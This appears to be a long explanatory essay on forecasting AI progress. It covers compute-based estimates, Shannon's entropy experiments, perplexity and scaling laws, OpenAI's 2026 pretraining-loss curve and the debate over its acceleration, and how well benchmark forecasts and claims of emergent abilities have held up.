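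Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by 0.7 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to language models, about 20 per cent, by the share of that work worth automating, 23 per cent, and by the likely savings. Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better language model but not for AI ten years later, which should be able to do many tasks it cannot do now.

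Erdil's alternative starts with the brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so their brain has used about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs had passed that amount by early 2023 without producing a human-level AI. Erdil concludes that AI still lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and he asks how much compute it would take to find one.

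For an upper limit he takes 10⁴⁵ FLOP, the most useful computation that evolution could have performed under the laws of thermodynamics. For a lower limit he takes what people had already spent on AI, somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He then gives every factor of ten in between the same chance of being enough. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three more factors of ten:

3 / (45 − 30) = 20%  or  3 / (45 − 26) = 16%

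Erdil halves the larger figure to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He expects the true chance to be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

This calculation still depends on a trend line, because it assumes thousandfold growth in about five years. That is fourfold growth a year, close to the historical rate for training runs. The assumption of equal chances also has little evidence behind it. Lowering the upper limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ raises the 20 per cent to 30.

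The approach does produce one forecast about the order in which abilities arrive that no one would draw from existing scores. Evolution has had far longer to refine sight and movement than scientific reasoning, so people probably have very efficient algorithms for catching a ball and poor ones for proving a theorem. Erdil therefore expects AI to match human scientific skill before human physical skill, whereas a widely used 2023 study of jobs had treated scientific skill as a sign that a task would be hard for language models to automate.

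## Predicting the next word, from Shannon to the loss curves of 2026

Pretraining loss, the measure Kaplan prefers to training compute, is a language model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns only to predict text. Later stages turn this base model into a product, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and giving useful answers.

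Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, tested people with nearly the same measure in 1951, long before these models existed. Since about 2017, researchers have been able to predict a model's loss before training it. That makes loss look ideal for a trend line, but predicting what a model with a given loss will be able to do is much harder.

### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon wanted to know how much information each letter of English carries when the reader already knows the letters before it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had a volunteer guess a hidden passage one character at a time, choosing from 26 letters and the space, and keep guessing until each answer was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the volunteer guessed 79 correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for eight.

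The quantity he was after is entropy, the average uncertainty about the next character:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible character and the sum covers all of them. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If all 27 characters were equally likely, English would have 4.75 bits per character. Knowing how common each letter is lowers that to about 4.0, and knowing the previous two letters lowers it to about 3.1.

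Nobody can tabulate the probabilities for longer contexts, because most long strings of letters never occur twice. Shannon instead used the knowledge of English that readers already have. An identical twin who always made the same guesses as the volunteer could reconstruct the passage from a list of how many guesses each character took. The list therefore contains all the information in the text.

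The numbers of guesses only set upper and lower limits on the entropy. Suppose the volunteer gets 80 per cent of characters on the first guess and the rest on the second. If every character was an 80–20 choice, the entropy is 0.72 bits per character. If 60 per cent of the characters were certain and the other 40 per cent were coin tosses, the record of guesses would be the same, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits. Shannon proved general versions of these two limits. He estimated the entropy of English, given the previous 100 characters, at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

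No predictor can have an average loss below the true entropy of the text. Shannon's experiment therefore showed that loss has a floor, but left its height uncertain by a factor of two.

### From guesses to perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers do not need to count guesses. They can calculate the cross-entropy, which measures uncertainty using the model's probabilities q in place of the true ones:

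H(p, q) = −Σ p log q

Cross-entropy equals the entropy if the model's probabilities are exactly right, and is higher otherwise. Nobody knows the true probabilities p, so researchers take a real text and average the negative log of the probability the model gave each token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like", and the researcher looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The table does this for each word after the first, with invented probabilities.

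| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average of the last column is 3.38, which is the loss. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 29. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely words. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.02, the loss would fall by 0.23 and the perplexity would fall to 23. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

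### From counting words to GPT-3

Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure how difficult a speech-recognition task was. Most language models of that period were n-gram models, which count how often each word follows a given sequence of one or more words in a large collection of text. Longer sequences should give better predictions, but most of them never appear in the collection, so there is nothing to count. In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues, also at IBM, used a model that predicted each word from the previous two to show that the entropy of English was at most 1.75 bits per character. This was still above the upper limit Shannon had found with human readers.

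Neural networks reduced the problem of word sequences missing from the training text. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a network that learned a list of numbers for each word, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. After training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom, the network could make a sensible prediction about a dog in a room. Its perplexity on one standard text collection was 252, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model.

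Researchers then spent years competing on the Penn Treebank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles, and their results allow a hindcast of GPT-3.

| Date | Model | Perplexity on the Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Large recurrent network | 78.4 |
| August 2017 | Improved recurrent network | 57.3 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 35.8 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.5 |

The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.18 a year from 2014 to 2019. At that rate it would have reached GPT-3's level in the spring of 2022, about two years after GPT-3 arrived. A line through only the 2017 and 2019 results gives November 2020, six months late. Neither is a bad forecast, although GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on far more text than the recurrent networks, an advantage that the earlier results could not reflect.

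But GPT-3 became famous because it could often do a new task correctly after being given a few examples in the prompt. A forecaster who had predicted the exact month when perplexity would reach 20.5 would have had no reason to predict this ability.

### Scaling laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error fell as they gave models more training data. The error followed a power law, which is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better model designs moved the line down but did not appear to make it steeper.

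*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which Kaplan wrote with colleagues before he co-founded Anthropic, extended the result to the size of the model and to training compute. For compute used efficiently, the law was

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. The exponent is small, so progress is expensive. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million.

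Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and separated the effect of model size from that of data:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited data. The first term is their estimate of the floor, the loss that would remain if N and D were both unlimited.

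The formula told developers how to spend their compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives

1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Almost all of Gopher's reducible loss came from too little data. The team therefore trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, which is 0.05 lower than Gopher's. Chinchilla also did better on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a difference of 0.05 in loss can matter a great deal.

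The floor's value is still uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 to data they had reconstructed from Hoffmann's charts, they got 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference is more than twice the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

OpenAI used a law of this kind to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction was accurate, although OpenAI had fitted the law, a power law with a floor, to small models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

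A scaling law predicts the loss for a given amount of compute. Predicting when a model will reach that loss also requires a forecast of how fast compute will grow. If the compute of the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the 2020 law implies that loss falls by about 8 per cent a year. That forecast fails if developers stop making their runs larger, as OpenAI did for a time after GPT-4.5.

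### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

Companies rarely publish the loss of their leading models. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. The test data is again OpenAI's own code, kept out of the training data. Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they could better understand and monitor their models.

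The table adds the perplexity for each loss.

| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

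These perplexities are far below those for newspaper articles because code is full of brackets, repeated names and fixed phrases. A loss of 0.76 is about 1.1 bits per token. If a token of code averages three or four characters, that comes to about a third of a bit per character, well below Shannon's lower limit for English. The figures are useful for comparing models on this code, but they don't show how close the models are to predicting ordinary English perfectly.

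OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Pachocki recalled that solutions to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. A forecaster would want to predict the date of such an event, so 0.76 is a natural threshold for a hindcast.

### When the old line would have reached 0.76

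Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast had underestimated algorithmic progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model shown on OpenAI's chart.

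OpenAI's main models of late 2025 had a loss of about 0.90. On the old slope, the date for 0.76 is

late 2025 + (0.90 − 0.76) / 0.022 = late 2025 + 6.4 years = early 2032

OpenAI had such a model by November 2026, so the forecast from the old line was more than five years too late. That gap is still shorter than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

However, the size of the error depends on which line is drawn. IT之家 gives more precise figures from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, including 0.876 for GPT-4.5, the large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. The next table shows other lines that a forecaster inside OpenAI could have drawn from these figures. It dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does.

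| Line | Fall in loss a year | Date at 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.080 | Early 2025 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 | 0.039 | Early 2028 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.017 | Late 2031 |
| METR's fit before February 2026 | 0.022 | Early 2032 |

The line's forecast in 2023 was almost two years too early. In 2025, it was about a year or five years too late, depending on whether the line included GPT-3.5. Including that model made a large difference because so much of the improvement before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After GPT-4, loss barely changed for more than two years, except in GPT-4.5.

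### Why the slope changed

The flat stretch had convinced many people that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, describes press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large runs. OpenAI's next model reportedly improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. But the article also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had improved as expected and that Anthropic had used it to produce training data for a smaller model that was cheaper to run.

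A shortage of chips was another reason to pause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after GPT-5's release in 2025, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of this size would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Researchers at Epoch AI expected the pause to end with GPT-6, which they thought would use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

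That was a better forecast than any trend line through the loss figures of the time, though it didn't specify a date or a loss value. A forecaster who tracked data centre construction could have expected loss to fall faster once the centres opened.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that this is the most likely explanation for the whole acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. It could then apply everything it had learned and use the extra computing power it had accumulated, in a few quick steps. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation.

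The 2020 scaling law gives a rough check. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 requires compute to grow by a factor of

(0.90 / 0.76)^(1 / 0.05) = 1.184^20 ≈ 29

At fivefold growth a year, that takes 2.1 years. The backlog gw describes is therefore about the right size to explain the fall without any unusual progress in 2026. The check is weak, because the exponent of 0.05 comes from ordinary text instead of code and the law has no floor on the loss.

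OpenAI gives a similar explanation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company says in a footnote that the acceleration came mainly from long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly from automation. The article also reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

The next forecast depends on which explanation is right. If OpenAI was catching up, the slope should flatten once the backlog is gone, and the average since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, is a better guide than the recent 0.156. Starting from 0.76 in November 2026, the line would reach 0.70 in the spring of 2028 at the average rate, or in April 2027 at the recent rate. If AI is increasingly improving its own training methods, it could reach 0.70 even before April. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as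 2027.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would help to show what caused the acceleration. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, compute would explain it, and if they lay well below that curve, OpenAI must have found better methods.

### Doubts about the measurement

Some of the bend could also come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

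A small test set alone probably can't explain the bend. Every model was tested on the same code, so if the sample was unusually easy, it was easy for all of them. A bigger risk is that newer models suit this code better. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training data as one of the things developers adjust. Training newer models on more code would lower their loss on code even if they had not improved at predicting anything else.

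Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that researchers commonly report perplexity on a single held-out set, which mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark measures how well a model predicts text from each of hundreds of sources. OpenAI's models could be tested this way. If the loss also bent downwards on novels and court judgments, a change in the amount of code would be an unlikely cause. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

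Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data. That is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model and much lower than the losses of OpenAI's 2025 models. This is some independent evidence against the idea that only OpenAI's recent models had adapted to OpenAI's code, though the two companies work closely together and may use similar training data.

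The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, is a more concrete problem. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worry that the chart makes no correction for this. Loss is an average per token, so it rises if the same text is divided into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose the new tokenizer needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be equivalent to

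0.91 / 0.95 = 0.958

on the new scale. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be 0.082 instead of 0.034, and a line through the two models would reach 0.76 at the end of 2027 instead of late 2031. The 5 per cent is invented, but it shows that a small uncorrected change could account for most of the old line's error. It could not have caused the fall after February 2026, because the change came two years earlier. It could only have made the years before look flatter than they were.

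Suleyman suggests comparing companies' models by loss per byte of text instead of loss per token, which would remove most of the problem. MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so its figures are already comparable.

Nobody knows the floor for this code. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it approaches the floor, and each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 removed 35 per cent of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, or 70 per cent if it is 0.70. A floor of 0.70 would also put the range of 0.68 to 0.70 out of reach. Wherever the floor is, the recent slope can't last, because it would take the loss to zero in late 2031, and a model with zero loss would predict every token of OpenAI's code with complete certainty.

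### Which ability appears at which loss

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have included the most important thing, which abilities a model would have. Yudkowsky, who had already objected to Bio Anchors, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

He and Nate Soares make the general argument in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a line which has been straight for many years will often continue for another year or two. But people usually want to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a certain height. Nobody can say in advance how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess, so developers have to train it to find out.

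Pachocki agrees, writing that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. He expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. A forecaster can therefore predict when loss will reach 0.70, but not which abilities will appear then. If almost any new ability would count as a success, the forecast is also very hard to prove wrong.

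The link between 0.76 and mathematics also does not show that lower loss caused the breakthrough. As thezvi points out, almost everything about these models improves over time, so a low loss and a new skill will often appear together. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was improving during the same months and may have contributed as much as the better base model.

Kaplan's reply of December 2026 allows a more direct test, because it includes models with nearly equal loss. He compared them on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

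| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses differ by only 0.002. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, whose extra ability came mainly from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. IT之家 reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

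GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o would have required a fall of 0.062, which would take almost three years on METR's old slope. o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o. A forecaster who relied on loss would have seen almost no progress in those months, at a time when Epoch AI finds that progress in mathematics and programming sped up.

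This result is compatible with Pachocki's view, because he treats loss as a measure of the base model, whose hidden abilities developers bring out later. He lists the metric's failure to count step-by-step reasoning among its weaknesses. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. On this view, much of what made o1 good at reasoning was already present in GPT-4, and reinforcement learning only had to develop it.

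If so, a forecast based on loss needs a second date, for when developers will work out how to use what the base model has learned. The first version of o1 came out in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4. Forecasters could not have told from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 how long that would take, or that the missing step was to reward a model for reasoning its way to correct answers. The gap could be much shorter for later base models, since developers now routinely apply reinforcement learning to them.

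MAI-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be used to test how well a base model's loss predicts its abilities after reinforcement learning. Different companies trained their base models, which have similar losses on the same code with the same tokenizer. If both received the same reinforcement learning and then had similar abilities, loss would be a good measure of what a base model makes possible. If one turned out to be much better at mathematics, even a correct forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict when the next mathematical breakthrough will come.

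## Language-model test scores, 2020 to 2026

Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what people want to know about a model. They count the exam questions or programming problems it gets right, so a forecaster can extend the trend without first guessing which abilities correspond to a given loss. But scores stop at 100 per cent, and many rise from near the bottom of the scale to near the top within a year or two. Curves fitted to average scores across many tests predicted the results of 2023 fairly well, but on single hard tests, models sometimes reached high scores years earlier than forecast.

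### Extrapolating GPT-3's scores

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and ran all eight on the same language tests. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) used the results to estimate how much more training compute a model would need for near-perfect scores.

Finnveden plotted scores against loss, then used the 2020 scaling laws to work out the compute for each loss. Plotting scores against model size would have made the line too flat, because all eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones, which therefore did unusually well for their size. His method assumes that models with equal loss do equally well on tests. That was reasonable for models that had only learned to predict text, but it did not hold for the reasoning models of 2024.

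Lucky guesses raise the score on some tests, so he rescaled the results:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

A model that answers 40 per cent of four-option questions correctly gets (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20 per cent. He sorted the tests into 11 categories, and most of them improved at similar rates along roughly straight lines. Because a straight line eventually passes 100 per cent, he also fitted S-curves:

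score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is loss or compute on a logarithmic scale, x₀ is the point where the score reaches 50 per cent, and k sets the steepness. Finnveden thought the S-curves made the better central forecast but were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. The data couldn't settle this, because noisy scores show where an S-curve bends only after the bend has passed.

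He concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least a thousand times more compute. A hundredfold increase would probably not be enough, while an increase of between 100,000-fold and a millionfold would more likely than not be enough. He didn't attach dates to this forecast, so the table adds them by starting from GPT-3's release in May 2020 and applying growth rates that Epoch AI measured later: fivefold a year for the compute used in the largest training runs, and a further threefold a year for better methods.

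| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Date from compute alone | Date with better methods included |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | Autumn 2024 | End of 2022 |
| 100,000 times | Mid-2027 | Late summer 2024 |
| 1 million times | End of 2028 | Mid-2025 |

Finnveden allowed for better methods and would not have been surprised by a gain of one or two orders of magnitude within five years. A threefold gain each year comes to 2.4 orders of magnitude over five years, so his estimate was a little low.

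In 2023 he compared his curves with GPT-4, which used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than twenty tests he had used.

| Test | GPT-4's score | Compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| School science questions (AI2 Reasoning Challenge) | 96.3% | Above |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues (HellaSwag) | 95.3% | On the curve |
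| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 87.5% | Below |
| Reading comprehension with arithmetic (DROP) | 80.9 | Below |

GPT-4's average score was on trend. Finnveden considered this slightly disappointing, since GPT-4 had also benefited from better methods and further training. However, he had updated the 2020 curves by adding results from Google's PaLM and replacing the old scaling laws with those from the Chinchilla work. The check therefore supports the method more than the original numbers.

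His updated curves suggest that reaching an average of 90 per cent would take about ten times more compute, and reaching 95 per cent about 1,000 times more.

### Competition mathematics and exam questions

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts from the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, which his research group had created, contains problems from school mathematics contests. Another, MMLU, is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The third tested recognition of actions in videos, and the fourth tested recognition of images altered to fool the program.

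| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges. The forecasters had expected MATH scores of 21 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2025, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3 per cent almost three years early. Google published the result on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so if Google had published a day later, Steinhardt would have recorded the MATH forecast for that day as too high.

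The earlier scores did not suggest such a gain. The best result in 2021 was 6.9 per cent, and researchers had tried only a few models on the problems. Minerva had been trained on a further 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. It also wrote out its reasoning and chose the most common answer from many attempts.

Extending the jump would have produced the opposite error, an overestimate. A straight line through the August 2021 and June 2022 results gives nearly 100 per cent for June 2023, and an S-curve gives 95 per cent, but the actual figure was 69.6 per cent.

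Steinhardt's own forecast for 2023 did much better, as he reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4 per cent, at the 66th. He had listed possible sources of improvement and guessed how many points each might add, rather than extending a trend line. Most of these sources contributed, but he forgot that larger models usually train on more data. He also thinks that about eight points on MATH came from training the model on step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer, which the researchers had done only to get solutions in a tidy format.

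### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI tried to predict a score as well as the loss. It used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that run correctly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average over problems followed a rough power law:

−mean of log(pass rate) = α / C^k

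where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes progress visible long before the score itself moves. If k is 0.176, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by two-thirds. Starting from 9, it falls to 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8. The matching pass rates are 0.01, 0.25, 1.8, 6.9 and 17 per cent, and on an ordinary chart the first three would be hard to tell from zero.

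OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and fitted the law to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method only works on problems that small models can already solve occasionally. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, which excludes those a forecaster would most like to know about. Extrapolating a steady trend could also give the wrong direction. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model judges whether a bet was sensible even though it turned out badly, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

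### Sudden jumps in ability

Unexpected jumps in ability were common enough to have a name, emergent abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues defined these in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) as abilities that small models lack and large ones have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' scores. On a chart, the score stays near the level of random guessing as compute grows by several factors of ten, then rises steeply.

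GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³ FLOP for the same set of arithmetic problems. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that difference equals about a year of growth, so a forecaster who knew the threshold for one family of models could still have predicted the wrong date for another.

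Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example. Scores had stayed flat as models grew, so GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was at fault and predicted that more scale would not help. PaLM, which had a similar design, later succeeded with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

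Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rules produced most of these jumps. Suppose a problem has L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts. If errors at different steps are independent, then

chance of a correct answer = p^L

In the invented series below, accuracy per step rises by exactly ten points a year on a ten-step problem.

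| Year | Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Problems fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2021 | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 2023 | 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 2024 | 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

A straight line through the scores for 2020 and 2022 reaches 35 per cent in about 2045, more than twenty years late. An exponential curve through the same two scores reaches it in mid-2023, too early. A forecaster who knew that the problems had ten steps could take the tenth root of each score and get the straight line in the second column.

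Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Scores rose suddenly in the larger models under all-or-nothing scoring, but improved smoothly when the team counted wrong digits in the same answers. The team also generated more test questions, because a test of 100 questions is too small to measure a success rate of one in a thousand. With enough questions, even the smallest models scored better than chance.

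"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed emergent abilities came. Over 92 per cent of these appeared under just two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model ranked the right option first.

### What the scoring explanation leaves open

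Wei and colleagues had already considered partial credit and judged it "at best an incomplete explanation". Some jumps occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single label and there are no per-step success rates to multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that choosing one option also imposes a cut-off. They found that LaMDA's jumps on such tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

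That result does not hold everywhere. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models throughout training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark. Scores began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, whether the metric was accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities in very small models.

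To be useful for forecasting, a smooth measure must also predict later scores. Wei and colleagues found that loss on the right answers to six BIG-Bench tasks fell steadily while the scores stayed near chance, but they could not use it to predict where the scores would start to rise sharply. The number of steps is known in the invented example but rarely in real tasks, where errors at different steps are also not independent.

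Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. A model that assigns 30 per cent to the right option scores a point if the other three get 25, 25 and 20 per cent, but scores nothing if one of them gets 45. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

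The all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to anyone who depends on the result, because a program with nine correct steps out of ten usually doesn't run. The scoring method helps explain the jump, but a company waiting for working programs would still see almost none for years and then a large number.

### Testing the forecasts backwards

Later researchers tried to measure very low success rates and to find out how far ahead they could forecast from them. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduced PassUntil, which samples a model's answers until one passes and so detects success rates that ordinary scoring records as zero. On HumanEval, the paper's prediction from overall pass rates was less accurate for one series of models than for another, and improved when the researchers made a separate estimate for each problem.

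*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a hindcast of this kind, in which a curve fitted to the pass rates of models trained with less compute was used to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most. On the benchmark used, the predictions were useful if the fitted models included some within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. Without them, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes just under three years to grow by a factor of 100, so that is roughly how far ahead the method could predict when a score would be reached, even with a perfect forecast of compute.

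In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) made dated forecasts for AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks that a model solves by changing existing code. They expected a score of 54 per cent by January 2026 with simple software around the model, and perhaps 87 per cent with the best software available. Their central estimate for when a model would reach 90 per cent was March 2026, with a 95 per cent range from October 2025 to September 2027.

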